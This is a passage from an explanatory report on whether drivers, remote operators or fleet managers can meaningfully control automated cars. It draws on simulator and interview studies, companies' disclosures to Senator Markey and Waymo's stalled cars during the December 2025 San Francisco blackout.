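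The added reasons therefore changed the models' decisions as well as their explanations. The largest model's agreement with the experts is less impressive, because the researchers chose the model and instructions for the next stage partly by how often the pair produced the experts' answer.

In that stage, they added an oncoming car and varied the circumstances. From the results, they estimated how much each change would affect the chance of passing:

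| Circumstances | Estimated chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away instead of 1.7 | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 11.9% |
| Instructions to explain the decision briefly | 0.2% |

As expected, a larger gap in the traffic made passing more likely. The effect of a hurried passenger surprised Suryana and colleagues, although there might be good reason for a car not to respond to a passenger's impatience. The time spent behind the cyclist had no significant effect, even though close following was one of the experts' main reasons for passing.

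The most worrying effect for tracking is that asking for a brief explanation cut the estimated chance of passing the cyclist almost to zero, although it changed nobody's reasons for passing. A model that gives the experts' answer under one set of instructions may therefore do so partly by luck. The researchers left out newer models because of cost and limited access, and none of the tested models was driving a real car, so the figures may not apply to vehicles on the road. Still, a company that wanted to use such a model in traffic would need to show that the length of the requested explanation did not affect the model's decisions.

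## Can the person in the driving seat be the one in control?

One way to fit automated cars into mixed traffic is to keep a human driver for difficult situations. The driver is in control only if she can notice the software's mistakes and act in time, even after an hour without any.

### Why supervising is harder than driving

A driver who is steering has to keep looking at the road, because the car would soon leave it if she stopped. A driver who is supervising can look away for a while, and usually nothing happens. She has to watch for a rare event, which people do badly. The psychologist Norman Mackworth described in 1948 how vigilance breaks down during a long visual search. Watching a car drive itself has the same effect because the task, though important, is too easy to hold a person's attention.

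Supervising can also be more demanding than it seems. *A practitioner's View of Driver Training for automated driving From Driving Examiners* (Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 study which found that automated driving lowers people's perceived workload, even though monitoring the automation places a higher cognitive load on them than driving.

After looking up, a driver whose attention has wandered has to rebuild her situation awareness, her understanding of what is around the car and what is likely to happen next. A cyclist who was beside her ten seconds ago may now be hidden behind a van. If she had been driving, she would have kept track of the cyclist. She also has to work out what the car is about to do, then move her hands or feet and choose between steering and braking.

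The person in the driving seat may not know which tasks are hers, because many cars combine several levels of automation and she can lose track of which system is active. *Safe co-drivership with AVs requires advanced Human-Vehicle Interaction and Driver Monitoring Systems* (2024), from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, calls this mode confusion. It lists mode confusion, falling alertness and smartphone use as the main threats to a driver's ability to take over.

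### Takeover time on a city street

Takeover time is the interval between a warning, or the first sign of trouble, and the driver's response. It depends on what she was doing and how complicated the scene is. Even short delays use up a lot of road:

| Time before the driver acts | Distance at 30 km/h | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8 metres | 14 metres |
| 2 seconds | 17 metres | 28 metres |
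| 3 seconds | 25 metres | 42 metres |
| 5 seconds | 42 metres | 69 metres |

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 20 metres ahead, and the software does not react. A car braking hard on a dry road, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, needs about 5 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 14 metres from 50 km/h. The driver therefore has to start braking within 1.8 seconds at 30 km/h and within 0.45 seconds at 50 km/h.

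At 50 km/h, the person in the driving seat would probably be too late to stop even if she had been driving the car herself. At 30 km/h, an attentive driver has a reasonable chance of stopping, but someone supervising the car who needs three seconds to look up and understand the scene will reach the pedestrian before touching the brake.

A supervisor is more useful when danger develops slowly, as it did in Tempe, where an attentive driver would probably have had time to act, or when the car can warn her. A Level 3 system can give her several seconds' notice if the car is approaching the edge of its operational design domain. But no system can warn her about a pedestrian its sensors cannot yet detect, so the software has to handle that emergency itself. With partial automation, the software may make a mistake without detecting it, which engineers call a silent failure, and the driver then has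 to notice the mistake without any warning.

### The skills a driver needs at each level

Even a driver who looks up in time needs the skills to take over. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, tried to count how many she would need at each SAE level. They used the engineer Jens Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into three types:

- Skill-based behaviour needs no conscious attention, like smooth braking for an experienced driver.
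- Rule-based behaviour follows a procedure the person has learned, such as giving way at a junction.
- Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning about an unfamiliar situation, such as how to recover from a skid for the first time.

Heikoop and colleagues started with a European driver who had just passed her test. They took 128 skills from a working group's list of what a driving test should cover, 65 kinds of knowledge-based behaviour from advanced driving courses, and 254 rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the 1968 treaty behind many national traffic laws. They then estimated how many of these the driver would still need while the automation was running, and what new ones it would add.

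| SAE level | Skills | Rules | Knowledge-based behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 254 | 65 |
| 1 | 114 to 127 | 250 to 255 | 65 to 81 |
| 2 | 114 | 250 | 81 |
| 3 | 43 to 114 | 66 to 250 | 34 to 81 |
| 4 | 0 to 40 | 29 to 51 | 0 or more |
| 5 | 0 to 39 | 0 to 29 | 0 |

Partial automation (Level 2) relieves the driver of only 14 skills and gives her 16 new situations to reason about. She has to coordinate with the system, understand which tasks it handles, and judge when she can safely do something else.

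The gap between the skills and rules a driver uses and those she may need is largest at Level 3. When the system does the driving, she may use as few as 43 skills, such as checking the tyres before she sets off. But she is still the fallback, so she may need all 128 when the system hands back control. By subtraction, as many as 85 skills and 188 rules can go unused until she needs them, compared with 14 skills and four rules at Level 2. At Level 4 she uses even fewer, but the design no longer relies on her to take over.

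The mismatch at Level 3 depends on where the system works. If it drives only in motorway traffic jams, the driver still does most of her driving herself and stays in practice. A system that could handle city streets would also take over applying the rules on priority, overtaking and vulnerable road users, so the better it coped, the less prepared the driver would be to replace it there.

These numbers show the direction of the problem better than its size, because the count gives checking the oil as much weight as emergency braking, and Heikoop and colleagues had to infer many of the figures for higher levels. It is unclear how far unused skills decay. The 2019 framework says some loss is generally expected, while the 2020 paper on driving examiners acknowledges that the danger still needed empirical proof. But even a driver who has kept all her skills needs time to use them.

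Heikoop and colleagues argue that as automation increases, the car's behaviour depends less on the driver and more on how its designers built it. For tracing, which requires a person who understands the system and answers for it, they conclude that designers, or possibly control-room operators, may be better candidates than the driver.

They also criticise the order in which manufacturers automate tasks. Cars first take over things most drivers do well, like keeping a steady distance, and leave drivers the difficult parts. Starting with tasks drivers do badly, such as parallel parking, would help them more. However, Heikoop and colleagues admit that tasks people find hard are often hard to program too.

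### What driving examiners think

Training might narrow the gap, and driving examiners know what ordinary people can learn. On 11 September 2018, eleven Dutch examiners met for about two hours to discuss meaningful human control of automated vehicles. Heikoop and colleagues recruited them through the CBR, which runs driving tests in the Netherlands. The researchers took minutes and separated the points everyone agreed on from those still in dispute.

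The examiners agreed that the way assistance systems reach the market is flawed, because nobody in the chain from designer to dealer is responsible for teaching buyers how to use them. A driver who does not understand her parking sensor may brake at the first beep, or may start to ignore all warnings if she hears too many that she does not understand. The examiners also wanted the systems to be intuitive, easy and even fun to use, since people avoid systems that frustrate them.

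"Human control of automated vehicles in urban traffic" describes "automation surprise" as a serious danger. This happens when a car does something its driver did not know it could do, or did not expect at that moment. One of the paper's examples is adaptive cruise control, which a driver can forget to switch off as she leaves a motorway. If heavy traffic had been holding the car back, it may accelerate on the exit road.

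The examiners objected most strongly to making drivers monitor automation, and urged designers not to require it. They monitor learner drivers for a living, and said the work was very demanding and took extensive training. They did not think everyone could learn to do it. They also recommended abolishing Levels 3 and 4.

That recommendation fits SAE's definitions poorly, because constant human monitoring is required at Level 2, the partial automation already common in private cars. The examiners' experience is therefore a better argument against partial automation than against the levels they wanted to remove.

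Opinions differed on how drivers could be trained. Some thought drivers could learn only through repeated experience, because the software's decisions were too opaque to teach. Others thought step-by-step lessons could help drivers anticipate what the software would do. There was some evidence for both views. In one study, drivers with experience of adaptive cruise control responded faster to a dangerous situation, and in another, suitable training reduced excessive trust. Airlines already train pilots rigorously to work with automation, in what is arguably a simpler environment than a road.

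Eleven people's opinions from 2018 cannot establish how most drivers behave, and the published account relies on minutes and the lead researcher's memory. But training remains a problem. *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* lists proper training as one of three essential components of control, along with informed decisions and enough information about the context and lawfulness of an action. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) studied how licensing bodies might test people on such systems, using experienced driving assessors and a "Wizard-of-Oz" vehicle, in which a hidden person does the work of the automation.

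### Feeling safe in a Tesla

People who use partial automation every day may learn its limits without formal training. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) examined whether drivers felt safe when the car did what they wanted. They used existing interviews with 103 people testing a beta version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a Level 2 system despite its name, and kept 99 after quality checks.

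A program searched the transcripts for places where a driver mentioned braking, accelerating, changing lanes or keeping in lane within a few words of a term such as "safe" or "trust". The researchers then read each passage and judged whether the car had tracked the driver's reasons, which here meant that it had carried out the manoeuvre as the driver expected. Adding up their results for the four tasks gives these totals:

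| How the driver felt | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Distrustful | 1 | 9 |

Drivers never described feeling unsafe when the car was doing what they wanted. This finding is weaker than it seems because the researchers used the same passage to judge whether a driver felt safe and whether the car was doing what she wanted. A driver who complains that a lane change felt dangerous also implies that she wanted a different one.

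The 13 cases in which drivers felt safe anyway are more revealing. Some drivers relied on being able to intervene. One almost always kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking. Another braked manually when the car approached stop signs too fast, but had never felt unsafe. These drivers had some control in the ordinary sense, since they expected particular mistakes and were ready to correct them.

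Other drivers felt safe because they thought the car knew better. One described it moving into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster about ten seconds later. This happened so often that the driver concluded "it can't be coincidence". Suryana and colleagues counted this as a failure to track the driver's reasons. On the proximity scale it looks more like a partial success, because the car served the driver's more distal wish for a quick trip but not the proximal expectation about lanes. The danger is that a driver this confident may also wait for the car's move to make sense when the car is wrong.

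The interviews have other limits. The researchers had no vehicle data to check what happened on the road. They counted the word "comfort" as a sign of both safety and trust, so the two categories overlap. They recruited volunteer software testers through social media, and these people may be unusually enthusiastic about the software. Later versions of Tesla's software may also behave differently.

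### Sharing the steering wheel

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, recorded both what drivers did and how they felt. Their simulator study compared two ways of dividing the steering between a person and the automation:

- In haptic shared control, both can apply force to the steering wheel at the same time. The driver feels where the automation is steering and can push against it.
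- In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The automation gave way when the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force, and gradually resumed once her force had stayed below that threshold for more than a second.

Twenty-four drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and used a force-feedback steering wheel. They drove 1.4 kilometres of two-lane rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles amid oncoming traffic. After practice runs, each person drove the route once manually and eight times with automation, four in each mode, in random order. Each run took about 103 seconds.

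The automation failed silently in all eight automated runs. The car steered towards a motorcycle as though the automation had not detected it, and would hit it unless the driver intervened. The researchers varied the motorcycle's position so that people could not learn where to expect it.

After each automated run, the drivers gave a score from 1 to 10 to seven statements. Five came from design properties that other researchers had derived from tracking and tracing:

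- I had sufficient control over the car.
- The car understood my intentions.
- I understood the car's behaviour.
- The car and I were working towards the same goal.
- I felt responsible for the driving.

The other two concerned safety and trust.

George and colleagues predicted eight differences in behaviour between the modes, and found four:

| Measure | Traded control compared with shared control | p-value |
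|---|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure began | 1.33 standard deviations longer | below 0.001 |
| Greatest force on the wheel | 0.57 standard deviations higher | below 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.35 standard deviations shorter | 0.03 |
| Number of interventions | 1.37 standard deviations fewer | below 0.001 |

Drivers who shared the steering reacted sooner, used less force and kept further from a crash, as measured by time to collision. This is how long the car would take to hit the motorcycle if both kept the same speed and direction.

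Some of the difference may come from how the researchers measured it. With shared control, they counted a reaction when the driver began to push against the automation. With traded control, they counted one when authority over the steering changed. They also counted interventions differently. The time to collision does not depend on these definitions, and it was also better with shared control, but by much less.

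The clearest link between behaviour and feelings was with steering conflict, which is how strongly the driver and the automation push the wheel in opposite directions. The more conflict there was, the less the driver felt that the car understood her (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). This was the only one of 15 predicted links that the data confirmed. With 15 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce at least one positive result about half the time, but this result remains significant after a standard correction for the number of tests.

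However, the automation followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand, and it would have tried to steer the same way whatever the driver wanted. It therefore failed the test for tracking, even when people felt the car understood them. George and colleagues suggest that careful tuning of the steering could create this feeling without any real adaptation to the driver. That would make the car more pleasant to use, but it could also lead a driver to trust software that does not respond to her reasons.

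The sense of control was misleading too. Slower reactions went with higher ratings of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014), the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. People also reported more control in the shared mode, where they reacted faster, which counts against complacency as an explanation. Perhaps late corrections have to be larger and so feel more like doing something. The result would not remain significant after the same correction for 15 tests, but it is a reason not to treat a driver's confidence as evidence that she can intervene in time.

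Further analysis suggested that drivers felt more control, understanding, cooperation, safety and trust when they shared the steering. The researchers had not predicted these differences, so other studies need to confirm them. Ratings for feeling understood and for responsibility did not clearly differ.

Drivers felt fairly responsible in both modes. The researchers had told them that the automation might cause collisions and that they had to intervene, which seems to have been enough for them to accept responsibility, even if the system's design limited their ability to act on it. George and colleagues link this to earlier research showing that observers blame drivers of partially automated cars for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. If drivers and observers both accept that the driver is responsible, the driver can become a moral crumple zone without anyone objecting.

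### What the drivers said

The drivers' answers to open questions at the end help to explain the scores. Being able to reach the wheel and override the automation easily gave them a sense of control. They lost it when forces acted against their intentions, in both modes, and one person found the forces in traded control more invasive. Several mentioned the effort of readjusting after an abrupt takeover. Being unable to change the speed made one driver feel less in control.

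Gentle forces helped people understand what the car was about to do, but strong ones felt intrusive. One driver also felt misunderstood when the car tried to return to its lane too early after overtaking, because returning then could have caused a crash.

People felt more responsible when overtaking and less responsible on monotonous stretches. One person felt less responsible after realising that the car could often complete a manoeuvre without help. Letting go of the steering could reduce the feeling of responsibility under traded control, as could being forced into a movement under shared control. Distrust made some people feel more responsible, which is a difficulty for manufacturers because they want drivers to trust the car but also to keep watching it.

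The study provides little evidence about city traffic. Its participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. The simulated road had no pedestrians. Drivers also had no pedals, although braking is often the best response when someone steps into the street. Because they were in a simulator, they had no real crash to fear.

The biggest gap concerns vigilance. Participants knew that the automation might fail, and it did so about every two minutes of automated driving. They never had to watch it drive perfectly for a month and then react to a single mistake. The study supports shared control as a way for an attentive driver to intervene, but it cannot show that shared control keeps the driver attentive. George and colleagues present the study mainly as a demonstration of their method and call for longer studies with a wider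 range of people.

### Should there be a driver?

The best reason to keep a driver is that she may notice what the software has missed. In the simulator, only the driver could save the motorcyclist. But automation may also detect a vehicle in the driver's blind spot or brake sooner than she can, and a driver who can always overrule it may do so when it is right.

The judgement of the person in the driving seat is most valuable when a decision can wait. If the car has stopped behind an unloading van, she can look around, decide whether to pass, and later explain why. She can satisfy both tracking and tracing, because the car follows her reasons and she understands what she is asking it to do. If a child runs out 20 metres ahead, she has no time for any of this. The people who decided how fast the car should go and how it should detect children have far more control over what happens next than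 she does.

Having a driver also makes accountability look simple, because police and victims have an obvious person to question. That is useful if she made the decision, but if she did not, she may become a scapegoat.

On a single trip, a driver can therefore be in control of some of what a partially automated car does, but not all of it. Her responsibility should be limited accordingly. It is fair to blame her for watching a film when she had agreed to watch the road, but not for failing to correct a sudden mistake by the car that even an attentive driver would have noticed too late.

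### What design can repair

Shared control can keep a driver's hands and attention on the steering, provided that the system's steering forces are gentle and easy to override. But because she has to keep steering, she loses some of the convenience that people buy automation for, and may prefer a system that requires less steering.

Clear authority is easier to provide. The car should show which tasks it is performing and make it obvious when that changes, so that a driver does not leave the motorway with cruise control still on. It can also wait for the driver's confirmation before it acts. One Tesla user stopped trusting the car's lane changes because it often chose the wrong lane, but gained confidence when able to confirm each one. Confirmation works for a lane change that can wait a few seconds, but not in an emergency.

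Driver monitoring systems use sensors to detect whether the driver is paying attention. TNO describes them as a promising remedy that still has many unknowns. A camera can detect a driver looking at her phone more easily than one looking at the road but thinking about something else. The system also has to act on what it detects, for example by stopping the car safely if the driver ignores an alarm.

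None of this creates more time once a pedestrian has stepped out. A lower speed does, but whoever sets the speed limit or programs the car has to choose it in advance. Better software makes crashes less likely, but it also gives the supervisor fewer mistakes to practise on and less reason to expect the next one.

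## Can a remote operator be the one in control?

A driverless taxi has no supervising driver, but people in a distant control room may help it out of trouble. Unlike a supervising driver, they can usually wait until a car requests help.

Waiting for requests also limits what the remote worker can control. A car requests help only when its software detects that something is unclear. If the software fails silently, for example by not recognising a pedestrian, the control room receives no request.

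### Monitoring, assistance and driving

Remote operation covers three kinds of work:

- In remote monitoring, a person watches one or more vehicles and can notice trouble that no car has reported.
- In remote assistance, she gives a car information, advice or permission while its software keeps driving.
- In remote driving, she steers and brakes the car herself, in real time, over a wireless connection.

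Someone monitoring a fleet might notice that twenty taxis have stopped on one street, but she would need another tool to move them. A remote assistant can suggest a way round an obstacle but cannot brake the vehicle. Only a remote driver has operational control, and she has it only while the connection is good.

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used remote staff. Most replied that their remote staff only assist the vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, said that its staff can only advise, and that a lorry acts on their advice only if its software can find a safe way to do so. Waymo said that its assistants do not continuously watch any car or group of cars.

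At very low speeds, the line between assistance and driving is less clear. Tesla lets its remote staff nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a car moving at no more than 2 miles per hour and drive it at up to 10. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained worker could use it to make the car creep onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles. As of February, staff had used the tool only in training. A person who decides when a car moves and which way its wheels point is close to driving it, even at less than walking pace.

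### One request from start to finish

Suppose a taxi turns a corner and finds cones across its lane. The companies' letters to Markey describe roughly the same procedure:

1. The software detects that the situation is ambiguous. Waymo's cars may request help even when the software could confidently proceed, as an extra check.
2. The car slows down or stops if it needs to. At Motional, a developer of driverless taxis, most requests come from cars that are stationary or moving very slowly.
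3. The car sends live images of its surroundings and a question, sometimes with a plan for the assistant to approve. Waymo's system passes the request to a free assistant who is certified for that type of question.
4. The assistant looks at the scene and answers. She might confirm that the lane is closed, or suggest a path round the cones.
5. The software compares her answer with what the sensors now detect. It can follow the advice, delay it or reject it.
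6. The assistant returns to a pool of available staff, and her next request may come from another city.

At Waymo, the whole exchange takes a matter of seconds on average. In most cases the software resolves the question before anyone has answered.

The check in step 5 catches some mistakes better than others. Waymo gave Markey the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into that path. Sensors can detect a cyclist, but they are less useful if the assistant has misread a sign, because the software's trouble reading that sign prompted the request. In the Austin school-bus case, the car accepted an assistant's wrong answer about the bus's signals.

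*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on the assurance every company had given Markey's staff that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. The case does cast doubt on it, at least for advice about what something means, but the assurance is more believable for advice that would send a car into a visible obstacle.

### What the companies disclosed

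Waymo's use of overseas assistants became widely known at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, when Markey questioned its chief safety officer, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The companies' letters and their later correspondence with his staff added these details:

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
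| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 0.15 in the US, 0.25 overseas |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not given |
| Zoox | United States | No | 0.33 at worst |
| Nuro | United States | No | 0.2 |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 0.1 to 0.14, or 0.5 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 0.3 from the vehicle, 0.08 to it |
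| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not given |

According to Waymo's letter, approximately 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported this accurately, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo employs 70 remote operators. The company probably employs at least three times that many, because it staffs the work day and night in shifts that typically last nine hours.

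Waymo treated its ratio of assistants to vehicles as confidential, but 3,000 vehicles and 70 assistants work out to about 43 vehicles per assistant. In practice, each assistant probably covers fewer, because some vehicles will be parked or charging at any moment.

About half of the assistants work in the Philippines. They hold Philippine driving licences and receive training in the road rules of the places they serve. A US-based team handles collisions and talks to the police. Markey's staff object that no other company relies on a substantial number of assistants without US licences. The worry is reasonable because many requests concern the meaning of local signs and signals. But a licence is only indirect evidence that someone knows the answer, and comparing how often assistants with and without US licences make mistakes would be more useful.

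All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Motional instead reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because the software resolves most of them without an answer.

Waymo's point is a fair defence of the software. But to judge whether there are enough assistants, the public also needs to know how often a car will not move until somebody answers, and Waymo withheld that number too. California's later figures on remote help supply part of the missing information, but only for one company in one state.

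### How far a car travels during a delay

Research cited by Markey's staff suggests that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. The worked example below shows how far a car travels in 0.3 seconds, half a second and five seconds. Half a second is roughly the round-trip signal delay between a Waymo car and an overseas assistant. Five seconds is an invented figure for how long an assistant takes to look at a scene and answer.

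| Delay | At 2 mph | At 10 mph | At 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 0.3 metres | 1.3 metres | 4 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.4 metres | 2.2 metres | 6.7 metres |
| 5 seconds | 4.5 metres | 22 metres | 67 metres |

A remote driver sees a pedestrian step out only after the video reaches her. If the delay is 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour is already 4 metres closer to the pedestrian than it appears on her screen, and it keeps moving while she reacts and her command travels back. At 10 miles per hour the car moves only 1.3 metres during the video delay, which is a good reason for Tesla's speed limit, though in a crowded street a pedestrian could be that close.

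In remote assistance, the transmission delay matters much less than the time the assistant needs to think. Markey's staff point out that Waymo's overseas delay is two-thirds longer than its domestic one, but the difference is a tenth of a second, which hardly matters when a stationary car will wait several seconds for an answer. If a child runs out in front of a moving car, an assistant could not react in time from either Michigan or the Philippines. Waymo accepts this, and explains that its software handles all collision avoidance because remote assistance is not designed for it.

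### How many requests 70 people can answer

Suppose, again for illustration, that each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. Seventy assistants can then answer 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars request help at the same moment, answering them all takes just over seven minutes, and 720 of the cars wait more than two minutes.

The queue clears much more slowly if new requests keep arriving. At 100 new requests a minute, the assistants reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute, so clearing 1,000 requests takes 25 minutes. If more than 140 arrive every minute, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts.

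An ordinary day does not come close to this. The California figures show 51,000 rides a day and about four instances of help per hundred rides, which is about 2,000 instances a day, or between one and two a minute. The 70 assistants also serve other states, and these figures may leave out requests the software resolved itself, but the margin still looks very large.

The staffing margin depends on cars needing help at different times for unrelated reasons. One taxi is blocked by cones in its lane, and an hour later another is blocked by a badly parked van. But a power failure gives hundreds of cars the same reason to request help at once. A company with enough operators for ordinary days could then be overwhelmed within minutes.

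### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted this check out of caution when it was first putting its cars into service. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and some cars stood waiting for an answer.

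Waymo was slow to publish the numbers. At a conference of the California Public Utilities Commission on 9 January, its representative declined to state how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, as reported in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company gave the commission a count and a partial timeline in a written filing, Waymo (2026). The city then gave its own version in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

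| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters begin arriving at the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's hotline about a car blocking an ambulance |
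| 5:55 pm | City staff call again about the ambulance, and Waymo suspends its service at about the same time |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of stalled cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. KQED and the county transportation authority (SFCTA) both reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, but they seem to have counted stops as cars. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

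The workload example partly explains this. If all 829 cars had requested help at once, 70 assistants working at the invented rate would have needed about six minutes to help them all, and about 550 cars would have waited more than two minutes. A car that got through one dark junction might have stopped for help again at the next, so a few hundred cars could have made well over a thousand long stops in an evening.

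The example does not explain the worst delays. The blocked ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a public transport vehicle was held up for 41 minutes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith speculates about several possible causes. The cars may have rejected every suggestion the assistants made, or Waymo may have sorted and assigned the requests badly. Some cars were also blocking one another, so an assistant could not free one without first moving another. Answering requests in the order they arrived would not help if the car at the front of the jam was last in the queue.

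Lost wireless connections are another possible cause of the trouble. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo attributes the trouble to the volume of requests and does not mention lost connections. The cause matters for the next emergency because extra remote assistants cannot help a car that cannot reach them.

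Emergency dispatchers who telephoned Waymo also had to wait. They called its hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one of them was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. In an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers had needed five calls and 38 minutes, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

The city's records also differ from Waymo's on how often emergency crews had to move a car. Waymo knows of two cases and the city documented at least four. City staff were too busy to record everything, so the real number could be higher.

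### What an assistant knows and can change

A car does track an assistant's reasons to some extent. For example, when a taxi is waiting behind a lorry, an assistant may have to judge whether the lorry is parked or queuing. The taxi goes round the lorry if she says it is parked and waits if she says it is queuing. It responds to her judgement on that one point, and a good deal can depend on it, as the school-bus case shows.

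But a remote assistant controls only her answers to the software's requests. She does not set the route or the speed, and the software may reject her suggestions. In San Francisco, an assistant could clear one car to cross one junction with a dark traffic signal. She could see that the requests that followed were about the same problem, but answering them would not stop the cars from requesting confirmation at other dark signals.

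A remote assistant also knows less about the street than a driver would. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car detects and see what it plans to do, but they get involved only when a request comes in. The assistant then has to build her situation awareness from scratch. If a fire engine turned the corner ten seconds before she joined, she may not know that more are coming.

Assistants also have some of the understanding that tracing requires. Waymo teaches them what its software can do, trains them on recordings of real events and recertifies them every six months. This training should help them answer questions correctly, but it doesn't necessarily teach them how hundreds of cars will behave in a blackout.

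Remote assistants also know that their employers will judge their work. Aurora links every recorded session to the worker's account. Waymo suspends an assistant's certification after a mistake until she has retrained, and May Mobility dismisses staff who keep making errors despite correction. Yet the companies insist that the software alone is responsible for the driving. Whatever her legal duties, an assistant could reasonably conclude that she may lose her job over a wrong answer but has no part in what the car does next.

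This would make her an easy person to blame. After a crash, investigators would find her answer in the log under her name, sent only a few seconds after the question. Waymo measures its assistants on speed as well as accuracy, so an assistant who answered too fast might have been doing what her job rewarded. She could become a moral crumple zone even though she worked thousands of miles away and saw the street only briefly.

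Tesla's remote drivers have a stronger claim to control. When one of them moves a stuck car out of a junction, the car goes where she steers, and she has trained behind a real wheel. She is in control of the recovery, and it is fair to hold her responsible if she carelessly backs into a parked car. But she takes over only after the decisions that left the car in the junction have been made.

### Who could have prevented the jam

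The fleet's managers probably had the most control over the San Francisco jam. They could suspend the service, add staff or change the rule about confirmation. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar view within two days. He told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

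That is mostly right, although software and management are hard to separate here. The confirmation rule was part of the cars' design and worked in smaller outages, but it became a danger because nobody revised it as the fleet grew. The managers also took almost an hour to suspend the service after the surge began at about 5 pm. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which might have shortened that delay.

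Waymo has also changed who makes the decision. At a city hearing in March, its director of product management said the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power failure, so that cars need not consult an assistant at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One person who understands the situation can then do what 70 assistants could not. This improves control, but it also makes a mistake more serious, because a wrong instruction would reach every car.

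Someone still has to answer for such decisions. At the same hearing, the manager of Waymo's incident response programme accepted full responsibility on the company's behalf for that evening's "communication gaps". He could not say how many extra staff Waymo had hired for future surges, according to KQED, and he would not commit to feeding the fire department's warnings about emergency scenes directly into Waymo's software. A manager who accepts responsibility but cannot make such a commitment may lack the authority that tracing requires.

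### Must the car be safe without help?

Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the blackout shows the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Koopman worries that when many unsure cars stop and request help at once, they can overwhelm the people helping them, and he warned that thousands of stopped robotaxis would be a problem (Mexico Business News, *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*).

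The companies reply that their vehicles do not depend on remote staff for safety. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe even if a remote assistant never responds, for instance by pulling off the motorway. Zoox's cars can pull over by themselves, and Waymo's are designed to find a safe place to stop if they lose their connection. If the companies are right, a slow or missing answer causes only a delay.

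A car that needed a remote assistant to avoid collisions would be unacceptable, given how far it travels in a few seconds. If the car avoids collisions itself, a slow response from the assistant need not cause a crash. But the software must also know when it is safe to pull over, which the Cruise taxi in San Francisco got badly wrong.

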